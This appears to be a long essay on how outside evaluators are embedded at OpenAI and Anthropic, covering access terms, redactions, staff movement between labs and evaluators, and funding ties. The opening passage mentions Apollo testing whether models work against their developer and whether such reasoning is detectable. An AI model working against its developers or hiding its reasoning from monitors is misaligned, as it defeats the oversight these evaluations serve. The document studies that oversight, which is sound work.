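Apollo's four claims are that training did not reward models for working against OpenAI, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. Organizing the work around claims suits both sides. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed this kind of design on September 30, and OpenAI's document from eight days earlier also built on specific safety claims that evidence could test.

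A fixed list of claims gives the evaluator a standard that OpenAI can't easily change later, but it also confines the evaluator to those claims. If an Apollo researcher finds a serious problem unrelated to the four claims, the agreed scope gives Apollo no clear right to pursue it. METR has more freedom at OpenAI in one respect, because it can set its own priorities, though only for the selected training run.

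Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and publication is secondary. Zvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. Such work may make models safer, but the public learns much less from it than from an assessment that ends in a report.

### What employees may tell evaluators

Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, Apollo can't publish information based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

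Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline. If logs show that the check never ran, Apollo can rely on the logs. If it has only the engineer's word, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the account, and can publish it only if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still report that it asked for an attestation and did not receive one.

The rule is reasonable in that employees can be mistaken about other teams' work, and a company has a fair interest in not seeing a casual remark published as a finding. The right to disclose a refusal also means that OpenAI cannot block a statement without readers learning that it blocked something. But the rule most restricts information that only people can supply, such as why managers overruled a warning. Apollo also has to describe a statement to have it confirmed, so OpenAI may be able to guess who made it, especially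 when OpenAI has chosen which employees Apollo can interview.

Employees outside that group can't easily approach Apollo in confidence either. If one of them contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI's staff already had a reason to be careful in dealing with outside evaluators. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who, according to a spokesperson, had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages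 to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

Both accounts could be accurate. Someone who gives an evaluator confidential material without permission has communicated with an evaluator and mishandled sensitive information. The dispute would then be whether OpenAI's policy should forbid such an exchange and whether dismissal was a fair response. Public statements don't show what the employees sent, if anything, so outsiders can't judge either point. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who believes Balesni will hesitate to speak frankly with the evaluators OpenAI has just invited in.

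### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the November program fell far short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She pointed out that an employee can normally talk to more than a list of approved coworkers. She valued interviews because staff can tell evaluators what they are missing, which is less likely when the company chooses the interviewees.

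Mother Jones raised similar objections and noted that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams. Its parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the magazine's clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

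OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak with employees not on the approved list and can use a process to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

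The reply is a fair defense of starting small. OpenAI also went further than any law required. Although Zvi thought it had broken Altman's promise, he was glad the program existed and thought the evaluators were well chosen. But the lack of a standard does not excuse OpenAI for delivering less than Altman promised. Altman had already supplied a standard, since OpenAI knows what its own employees can see.

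### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

Anthropic gave METR better terms, but an evaluator can fully control its conclusions and still be unable to show readers why it reached them. This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic had given METR internal data and staff interviews so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on what was missing.

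METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secrets they protected.

The loss affected one of the report's most important claims. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A reader who suspects that something like a shortage of computing power will slow progress has to take METR's word that it considered the evidence and saw no such limit.

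Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

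His second reason is serious, because someone with no financial interest in Anthropic could also want to withhold a recipe for faster AI development. But the same redaction serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and Anthropic alone decides what to redact. A board committee or a regulator with access to the full text could check whether the safety reason holds without publishing the recipe.

METR could still disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had the same power to redact this review, and METR said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

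McCandlish said the acceleration study had begun well before the embedding program and was separate from it, so it isn't a test of the October 15 terms. Those terms allow redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Whether the missing evidence would have been published under them depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories. An explanation of why research is speeding up might well involve architecture. If Anthropic redacted it for that reason, METR could publicly question the decision, but it would have to do so without using the redacted information.

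### The conditions evaluators asked for

Evaluators tried to set a common standard before most of these agreements existed. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter on September 18, six days after the pledges. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every frontier developer to embed evaluators and sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No payment should depend on what they find.
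2. Developers should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Developers should limit non-disclosure agreements and give evaluators prompt, unfiltered contact with the board. A time-limited process should allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
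4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or through their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI. METR published its own conditions on October 14, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

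Charnock, Williams and colleagues give more operational detail, recommending continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A developer that refuses a request for information should have to give the evaluator a specific reason. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer should publish its plan for responding to the recommendations. By this standard, Apollo's four months at OpenAI would count as a useful interim step, but fixed or periodic reviews are not equivalent to continuous ones.

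Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to the Forum's conditions on editorial control, though it keeps model architecture off limits. OpenAI's agreements fall further short, particularly on access and direct conversations with staff. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the September letter in a personal capacity, and the head of governance also chairs the Forum. Yet in November Transluce accepted access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved. The letter didn't commit anyone to refuse a weaker offer, and some access may well be better than none, but minimum conditions put little pressure on a developer if evaluators will accept less.

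Even the Forum's full list would leave developers with a powerful way to influence evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1, a longer standard the Forum wrote for independent evaluations, because it cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current assessment. He imagines an evaluator who writes a favorable report partly for fear of not being invited back. The Forum's letter forbids retaliation, but a company that does not renew an agreement can say its priorities have changed. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

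Bak-Coleman is right that a contract for one assessment can't solve this. A long agreement with fixed terms would help, because the evaluator could publish several critical reports before the agreement came up for renewal, but a legal right to access would help more.

### What moved the terms

The Hugging Face breach was probably the main cause of the pledges. Altman made his after details of the attack had alarmed the public and much of the AI field. Staff pressure may also have contributed at Anthropic, since CNBC reports that Amodei published his September essay after researchers had left the company and voiced concerns about existential threats. Neither the breach nor staff pressure explains the later contracts very well, because both companies still sought strict editorial control in early October, after the same summer of incidents.

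Rivalry between the companies explains why Altman answered Amodei within a day, but it had less effect on the details. OpenAI had a month to study Anthropic's published terms and still offered narrower access. Matching a rival's access is harder than matching its public promise, because it means giving outsiders access to more code, messages and staff.

Anthropic announced its terms only days after Reuters revealed the dispute, but Reuters' source dates the change in Anthropic's talks to October 8 or earlier, before the story appeared. Reporters' questions could have reached the company by then, so the press may have helped. METR published its conditions one day before Anthropic's announcement, too late to have caused the change. METR may have made the same demands in private, but no report describes an evaluator walking out of the talks.

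Anthropic offered METR much more than it offered SecureBio, and said that it wanted to approve reports by new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. METR's record therefore gave it some leverage, because Anthropic had promised credible outside scrutiny and METR had credibility that an unknown firm lacked. But OpenAI agreed only to a narrower assessment than METR had proposed, so the leverage METR got from its record still depended on what each company was willing to accept.

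This gives the builders' case some support. Anthropic, the company most often called safety-motivated, hosted the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, made the first public pledge and gave the broadest known terms. But OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood inside when Amodei made his pledge, because an incident had given it strong reasons of its own to want an outside investigation. And if Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic was still asking for strict control over publication three weeks after Amodei had promised to do without it.

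## Staff movement between developers and outside bodies

Some outside evaluators used to work for the companies they now examine, and some may work for one later. Critics see these moves as a reason to doubt evaluators' independence. Defenders reply that few people understand frontier models without having worked near them.

### What staff ties could do

Some skills are easiest to learn inside a developer. In a fundraising post, METR wrote that companies' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of training and safeguard development. People who have done that work should be better at judging those arguments. If expertise is what matters, former employees should find more problems than colleagues who never worked at a developer, at every company they examine, and this advantage should shrink as their knowledge ages.

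Former employees may also keep a developer's assumptions and friends. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping* argues that evaluators who share the companies' culture will worry about the same failures and test for the same things. If so, they would overlook the same dangers as the companies' own safety teams, and so would evaluators who never worked for a developer but move in the same circles. Friendships would have a narrower effect, leading evaluators to be gentler with the companies where their friends work.

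An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it. This would make reports more lenient towards likely employers, especially while they are hiring. But the same hope can also make an evaluator more thorough, because a company that wants a skilled safety researcher may prefer someone who found a flaw its own staff had missed.

With enough data, a researcher could tell some of these effects apart. Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator reports an average of four serious problems per assessment at a company that later hires her, and six at other companies. The company may simply be safer than the others. To allow for that, the researcher looks at colleagues who never left, and finds that they report five problems at the same company and six elsewhere. The evaluator's leniency towards her future employer is then

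(4 − 6) − (5 − 6) = −1,

or one problem per assessment that the company's better practices do not explain. If she were unusually skilled, she would find more problems everywhere and the subtraction would remove the difference. Shared assumptions would disappear from the result too, because they would lower everybody's counts. To detect those, the researcher would need assessments of the same systems by people from a different background.

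AI evaluation reports offer far too little data for this because teams write them together, the reports cover only a few companies, and those companies redact some of the findings. The best available evidence is therefore people's career histories.

### Careers in both directions

METR's short biography of its founder, *Beth Barnes*, describes her work with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning. At OpenAI, she helped develop safety targets and tested code-writing models before their release for misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Testing for misalignment before release is now a large part of METR's work.

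The UK institute's leaders have similar backgrounds. The entries below for Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield come from the institute's own description of them, quoted in the adviser's essay. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and led the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, before becoming head of safety at the US institute that preceded CAISI. The other entries come from METR's biographies of Chris Painter, Tom Cunningham, Megan Kinniment, Tim Hua and Paarth Shah.

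| Person | Role outside developers | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | Founder and chief executive, METR | DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Chris Painter | President, METR | US Defense Department's AI center; machine learning for medicine and biotechnology |
| Tom Cunningham | Technical staff, METR | OpenAI's economic research team, Facebook, Twitter, Stockholm University's IIES |
| Megan Kinniment | Leads benchmark creation, METR | Center on Long-Term Risk, Future of Humanity Institute, 1DaySooner |
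| Tim Hua | Alignment assessments, METR | Transluce, Walmart |
| Paarth Shah | Software engineer, METR | Startups, including seven years at percipient.ai |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK institute | Led OpenAI's governance team |
| Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield | Chief scientist and research director, UK institute | Between them, led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford |
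| Paul Christiano | Head of safety, former US institute | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center |

Two of the six METR biographies, those of Barnes and Cunningham, list a job at OpenAI or DeepMind. Six people are too few to represent METR, and they are not a random sample. On November 24, 2026, METR named 25 technical staff but did not give their careers, so the list alone does not show what share have worked at a developer. The list also changes quickly, as it had 27 names two days earlier.

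The careers show that the most senior people are more likely to have come from a developer than a critic of evaluators would like. But METR also gives important work to people who did not come from one. Kinniment, whose biography mentions no developer, leads the creation of benchmarks, which are among METR's best-known products.

Moves from evaluators to developers are harder to document. The adviser, who was looking for such ties, knew of one person who had left Apollo for Google DeepMind. He also pointed out that two of Apollo's co-founders had left for Goodfire, which he described as a startup that uses research on models' inner workings to make models more capable. A reader objected that this is only part of what Goodfire does. Either way, Goodfire does not train frontier models, so the co-founders moved from one outside body to another, as Hua did when he went from Transluce to METR.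 Moves between outside bodies count slightly against the worry about future jobs, because they mean that an evaluator can build a career without joining a developer.

A developer can also try to buy the outside body. Zvi relays a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. A sale would have made Goodfire's whole staff OpenAI employees at once and probably made its founders rich. METR is a nonprofit, so its founders have no shares to sell to a developer.

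Some personal ties go beyond a shared employer. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, cites a New York Post report that Christiano was once Amodei's housemate as well as his colleague at OpenAI. The article also objects that Barnes had close ties in college to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that several METR staff came from Oxford. It concludes that these ties create opportunities for bias, fraud and corruption.

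That conclusion goes much too far. The housemate led METR's former parent organization, from which METR announced its separation in 2023, and The Blaze does not identify any finding that METR changed for a friend. A reader of the adviser's essay argued more generally that critics should object to specific decisions rather than infer harm from associations. This is a good answer to accusations of favoritism, but it works less well against concerns about shared assumptions, because if nobody thought to test for a danger, there is no decision to criticize. If evaluators and developers' safety staff learned to think about AI risk in the same small community, both could honestly miss the same danger.

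### What the comparison with finance supports

The same reader defended movement between evaluators and developers by comparing it with finance, where people often move between Wall Street and the Treasury or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The reader argued that regulators need staff who understand financial systems, and that such people are rare enough to make some movement inevitable. The adviser accepted that a few senior staff from industry can be good for an evaluator. He objected to the combination, since the same organizations also depend on companies for access and call them partners.

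Financial regulators hire from industry because they need its expertise. AI evaluators have the same reason to do so, given how complicated METR says safety arguments have become. But the fact that regulators tolerate a revolving door doesn't show that it is harmless, even in finance.

Financial regulators also have powers that limit the damage when an official goes easy on a firm. The SEC can demand records and bring cases, and a colleague or successor could still use those powers. A nonprofit evaluator has no such powers, so if it misses something while it has access, it may not get another chance to find it.

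People who want to work on the most capable AI models also have only a handful of companies to choose from. METR has already worked with five large developers, so its staff can hardly avoid examining a company that might one day hire them. Someone who leaves a financial regulator, by contrast, can choose among many banks and law firms, and will have dealt with only some of them. Competition between developers reduces this conflict of interest a little, because an evaluator who has offended OpenAI could still find work at Anthropic or Google.

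### Former employees who became critics

Working at a developer does not seem to make people reluctant to criticize it, since some of the harshest critics are former employees. Kokotajlo, who complained that the companies hold all the bargaining power, used to work at OpenAI. Zvi reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms OpenAI offered its embedded evaluators unacceptable. Their criticism is also better informed because they know what access an OpenAI employee normally has.

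These critics are unrepresentative, however, because people who leave a company over a disagreement are more likely to speak out than people who leave on good terms. A public critic may also have given up on working for the company again, whereas an evaluator has to keep dealing with the company after publishing its criticism. The dismissals at OpenAI in October may also have made some current employees more cautious, whatever the company's reasons for them.

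METR is a better test of whether past employment at a developer affects an outside body's independence, because its founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI and METR still needs OpenAI's cooperation. It investigated the Hugging Face attack and told readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust oversight. Barnes's past evidently prevented neither the investigation nor the warning, but it could have influenced which questions METR asked, and published criticism cannot rule that out.

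### Competing for the same people

METR wrote in a fundraising post that it has to "compete with labs directly for talent" because it must hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers. It said it mainly needed new researchers and engineers to publish more and better work. It also said that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree, especially as AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

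By September 2026, hiring had become a bigger obstacle for METR than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider METR had raised substantial funding but still struggled to hire enough researchers. It had about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes worried that the number of people able to evaluate frontier systems independently was growing too slowly.

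Developers therefore have some power over evaluators that no access agreement mentions. A developer can raise its pay and leave METR with fewer people to examine it, even if it intends no harm. The alternative is to train people who have never worked at a developer, and the careers of Kinniment, Hua and Shah suggest that this is feasible for some jobs. It is probably harder to train them for the job METR emphasized in its post, judging a company's claims about how it trained a model.

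Competition for staff also helps evaluators in one way. If METR can pay half a million dollars, its researchers have less financial reason to hope for a job at a developer, and developers' employees have another place to work. High salaries may therefore protect independence better than a written promise to be impartial, though they are usually discussed as a recruiting cost. They still can't fully match an offer that includes shares in a fast-growing company.

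### Whether the former employer must care about safety

The builders' case requires evaluators to depend on safety-motivated developers in particular, and the careers above give that claim only limited support. None includes a job at Anthropic. The developer jobs were mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, which count as safety-motivated only under a generous definition, and if they do not count, these evaluators were trained at ordinary companies.

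Barnes tested models for misalignment there, and Leung led a governance team. A company indifferent to safety would still employ people who can train models, find their faults and run large experiments, because it needs them to make a product that works well enough to sell. But it might not pay anyone to test whether a model was working against its developers, or to think about how governments should regulate the company. Without safety-motivated developers, evaluators could probably still hire good engineers but would have to teach them more of the safety work themselves.

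Outside bodies could provide some of the training in evaluation. Hua learned behavioral evaluation at Transluce and through two fellowships. This route was not open to Barnes, who left OpenAI before METR existed. It depends less on any developer's motives, but it may still depend on developers indirectly if the people who teach evaluation learned it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The need for current knowledge is harder to avoid. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, and companies have changed how they train models since then. METR must either keep hiring people who recently left developers or learn about current methods another way, such as by embedding researchers at a developer. The six METR researchers at Anthropic can study its current practices without having been employees, but Anthropic can end that arrangement, whereas it can't take back a former employee whom METR has hired. An evaluator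 that hires fewer people from developers may therefore rely more on developers' permission.

### Rules for individuals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how outsiders should check developers' safety claims, calls for rules on auditors' personal conflicts of interest. These include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods before people move between industry and auditing, in either direction. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI, and the other listed authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce.

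A stricter rule than disclosure would forbid auditors to hold shares in the company they audit, and it is the easiest to justify. A former employee who kept shares could lose a lot of money by writing a report that delays a product, and readers could not tell whether that risk had affected the wording. An evaluator would lose little expertise under the rule, because former employees keep their technical knowledge when they sell their shares. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so the rule might keep some former employees from leading an audit until they find a buyer.

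Disclosing shares would be a weaker safeguard than selling them. If a lead auditor disclosed a million dollars in shares, readers would know to be suspicious but not which conclusions to doubt. Disclosure is more useful for friendships, because no rule can require people to end them. METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

Existing rules on shares differ in what they prevent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires its outside evaluators to be independent of it, for example by holding no shares in the company. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list, though the policy does not treat index funds as a conflict. A trading ban stops people from profiting on inside knowledge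 but does not by itself make them sell shares they already own, so an auditor subject only to a trading ban could keep a financial stake in the company being audited.

Neither kind of rule addresses shared assumptions or the hope of a future job. Recusal, in which someone with a conflict stays out of an assessment, can help with loyalty to a former employer, but it is difficult for a small organization. If Barnes, METR's chief executive, stayed out of every assessment of a company she had worked for, she would have no part in METR's work on OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Recusal is more practical for junior staff, who are easier to replace on a project.

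A cooling-off period most directly addresses evaluators' hopes of being hired by the companies they assess. Evaluators who can't join a company for a year or two after assessing it have less to gain from pleasing its managers. But the rule makes evaluation less attractive to people who want to keep that option, and METR already struggles to recruit. Evaluation organizations also have little control over former staff, so the rule would work best if developers promised not to hire them during the waiting period.

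Waiting periods for people coming from developers have a greater downside, because these people are valuable for their recent knowledge. Someone who left OpenAI when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and waited a year to become an evaluator would have missed METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. A narrower rule would let evaluators hire such people immediately but bar them from assessing their former employer for a fixed time. OpenAI's former staff could then examine Google or Anthropic while their knowledge was still fresh.

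Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and strict waiting periods in both directions would make that harder. They suggest that organizations lacking some kind of expertise could subcontract or form consortia. A consortium could also make recusals less disruptive, since another member could supply a replacement. It might also expose shared blind spots if some members came from fields such as aviation safety or financial auditing and had not learned about AI risk from the same people as the others.

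## Money tied to frontier developers

Evaluators that compete with developers for staff need a lot of money, and much of the private money for AI safety comes from people who own part of a developer. METR refuses payments from AI companies, but critics argue that the companies' wealth reaches METR and other outside bodies anyway.

An evaluator could come to depend on support tied to frontier developers in four ways. A developer can pay a fee for an evaluation, let the evaluator use its models for free, or make a grant, either directly or through a foundation. People whose wealth is in the developer's shares can also give to the evaluator or to a fund that supports it. In each case, the evaluator's independence depends on who can cut off the support and whether that person could make it conditional on what the evaluator finds.

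### Fees for evaluations

A developer that pays a fee can end the contract or decline to renew it. Agreeing on the price in advance makes it harder for the developer to link payment to the result, but it can still hire someone else next time.

Anthropic pays Faculty for its embedded evaluation and also does business with Faculty's parent, Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose much more than Faculty's fee by offending Anthropic. A report that scared customers away from Claude could also hurt the joint business, even if Anthropic took the criticism well.

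A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Accenture would struggle to meet that standard because of its partnership with Anthropic. But it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, whereas a small nonprofit that depended on Anthropic's fees might have to close. In financial auditing, companies pay their own auditors, but since 2002 US law has barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. That precedent supports letting Anthropic pay Faculty, but it counts against the partnership with Accenture.

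Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for funding evaluators, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR already uses its own money and tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that measures AI progress, takes paid work from developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidize its clients, and it spends any profit mainly on public research. Before taking a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence.

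One of these contracts caused a public dispute. In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The contract barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until about the time that December when OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know that OpenAI was paying or that it could see most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, acknowledged in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

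The harm from OpenAI's funding was that readers compared o3 with rival models without knowing that OpenAI had commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark and seen most of the answers. Nobody showed that the money had changed a score. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% or so that OpenAI had announced. The two tests probably differed in computing power and in the problems they used, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI exaggerated. Still, Epoch was willing to publish a result that was awkward for a client, and OpenAI remained a client. Epoch lists two FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data. It also now promises to disclose any industry sponsorship or data access agreement.

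If OpenAI pays Apollo for the work under their contract, the four agreed claims give Apollo some protection, because OpenAI can't easily withhold payment by complaining that Apollo studied the wrong thing. But the agreement lasts only four months, so Apollo could be hoping for a renewal while it writes its reports. If the work is unpaid, Apollo has no income at stake but still needs OpenAI's permission to continue. Readers of Apollo's reports should know whether OpenAI pays for the work.

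### Free use of models

METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given METR access and free tokens. Developers have supported METR this way from early on, since *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying developers provided compute credits for its research. In an old fundraising post, METR wrote that several developers gave it free access even when it wasn't evaluating their models.

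A developer that hasn't promised to keep providing free tokens can stop without giving a reason, so it could stop because it disliked a report. But METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably afford to buy the tokens itself.

Free tokens can also be a cheap way for a developer to gain goodwill. If the developer sells tokens for more than they cost to produce, METR saves more than the developer spends. METR could help readers judge the conflict of interest by publishing what each company's tokens would have cost to buy.

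### Grants from developers and their foundations

A company that makes a grant can choose the recipient, attach conditions and decide whether to renew it. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic is donating $150 million to a fellowship program that places coaches with nonprofits to help them use AI. Its headline includes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". The program doesn't pay for evaluations, but it gives a wide range of nonprofits a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

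On October 18 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The fund may become a much larger source of money. *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial from the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, values the shares at $48.25 billion, based on Anthropic's last private valuation. It also notes that the announcement gave no date for the approval and did not explain how the fund would be governed.

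Whether Anthropic can punish a critic through the fund will depend on who governs it. If company executives choose the recipients, a grant to an evaluator would differ little from a payment by Anthropic. An independent board would make retaliation harder, although the fund's value would still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about 26% of the company when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. A grant from the foundation to a group that tests OpenAI's models would therefore come from the company's controlling owner. This could become a practical problem because one of the foundation's main areas is AI resilience, according to Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving. Smith (2026), who interviewed Berger for *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, expects the foundation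 and Coefficient to be the two main vehicles for the new AI wealth. METR does not list the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's planned fund among the supporters it names.

### Gifts from people who own shares

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna were early investors in Anthropic and have supplied most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give about $2 billion in 2026, though it also funds global health and animal welfare. Redwood Research, which worked with METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger said that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

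Epoch depends on Coefficient even more visibly. Since June 2022, Coefficient has given it about $47.8 million, or roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. Nearly half came in a single grant in October 2026. Epoch lists only donations of at least $70,000 and doesn't say how much it earns from paid work, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income must be lower.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. He also pays for many of the grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. METR lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of support, and Epoch has received money both through the fund and directly from Tallinn.

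Neither fortune came from AI, and Berger says Coefficient became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, well before Anthropic existed. The builders therefore can't credit a safety-motivated developer with creating this source of money. But Anthropic's success has probably made it much larger, and will create new donors.

The table shows what is public about the largest holdings. It draws on a *New York Times* article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), the Associated Press report in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and the sources already named. A dash means no information.

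| Holder | Shares | Transfer to charity |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Anthropic stake worth billions; exact size undisclosed | Moved to an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025 |
| Tallinn | Led Anthropic's 2021 round; present holding undisclosed | — |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | About 240 million Anthropic shares each | Pledged 80%, worth $112 billion at the listing price |
| Anthropic's other employees | Amounts vary | Anthropic matches gifts of shares |
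| Anthropic | 5% of its shares planned for the Public Benefit Fund | Needed stockholders' approval when announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI in October 2025 | The foundation is itself a nonprofit |

A spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna said they moved their stake to a nonprofit, which he would not name, so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The transfer removes the couple's financial conflict, but the nonprofit can still give away more money if the shares rise in price.

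Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims in a social media post that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, holds the shares and that they make up most of its portfolio. He says their value grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. That growth is plausible, because Financial Express reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. The same 15.7-fold increase would turn $500 million into about $7.8 billion, before any dilution by new shares. But this calculation doesn't confirm the starting value or that Good Ventures holds the shares.

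If Bass is right about who holds the Anthropic shares, Coefficient's grants depend heavily on Anthropic's share price. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient. But Bass is wrong to say that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no money from AI companies and does not list Coefficient among its supporters, which include The Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK institute. METR does receive some money from Anthropic investors, at least if Tallinn paid for any of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. METR's list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much.

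### Pledges and the stock market listing

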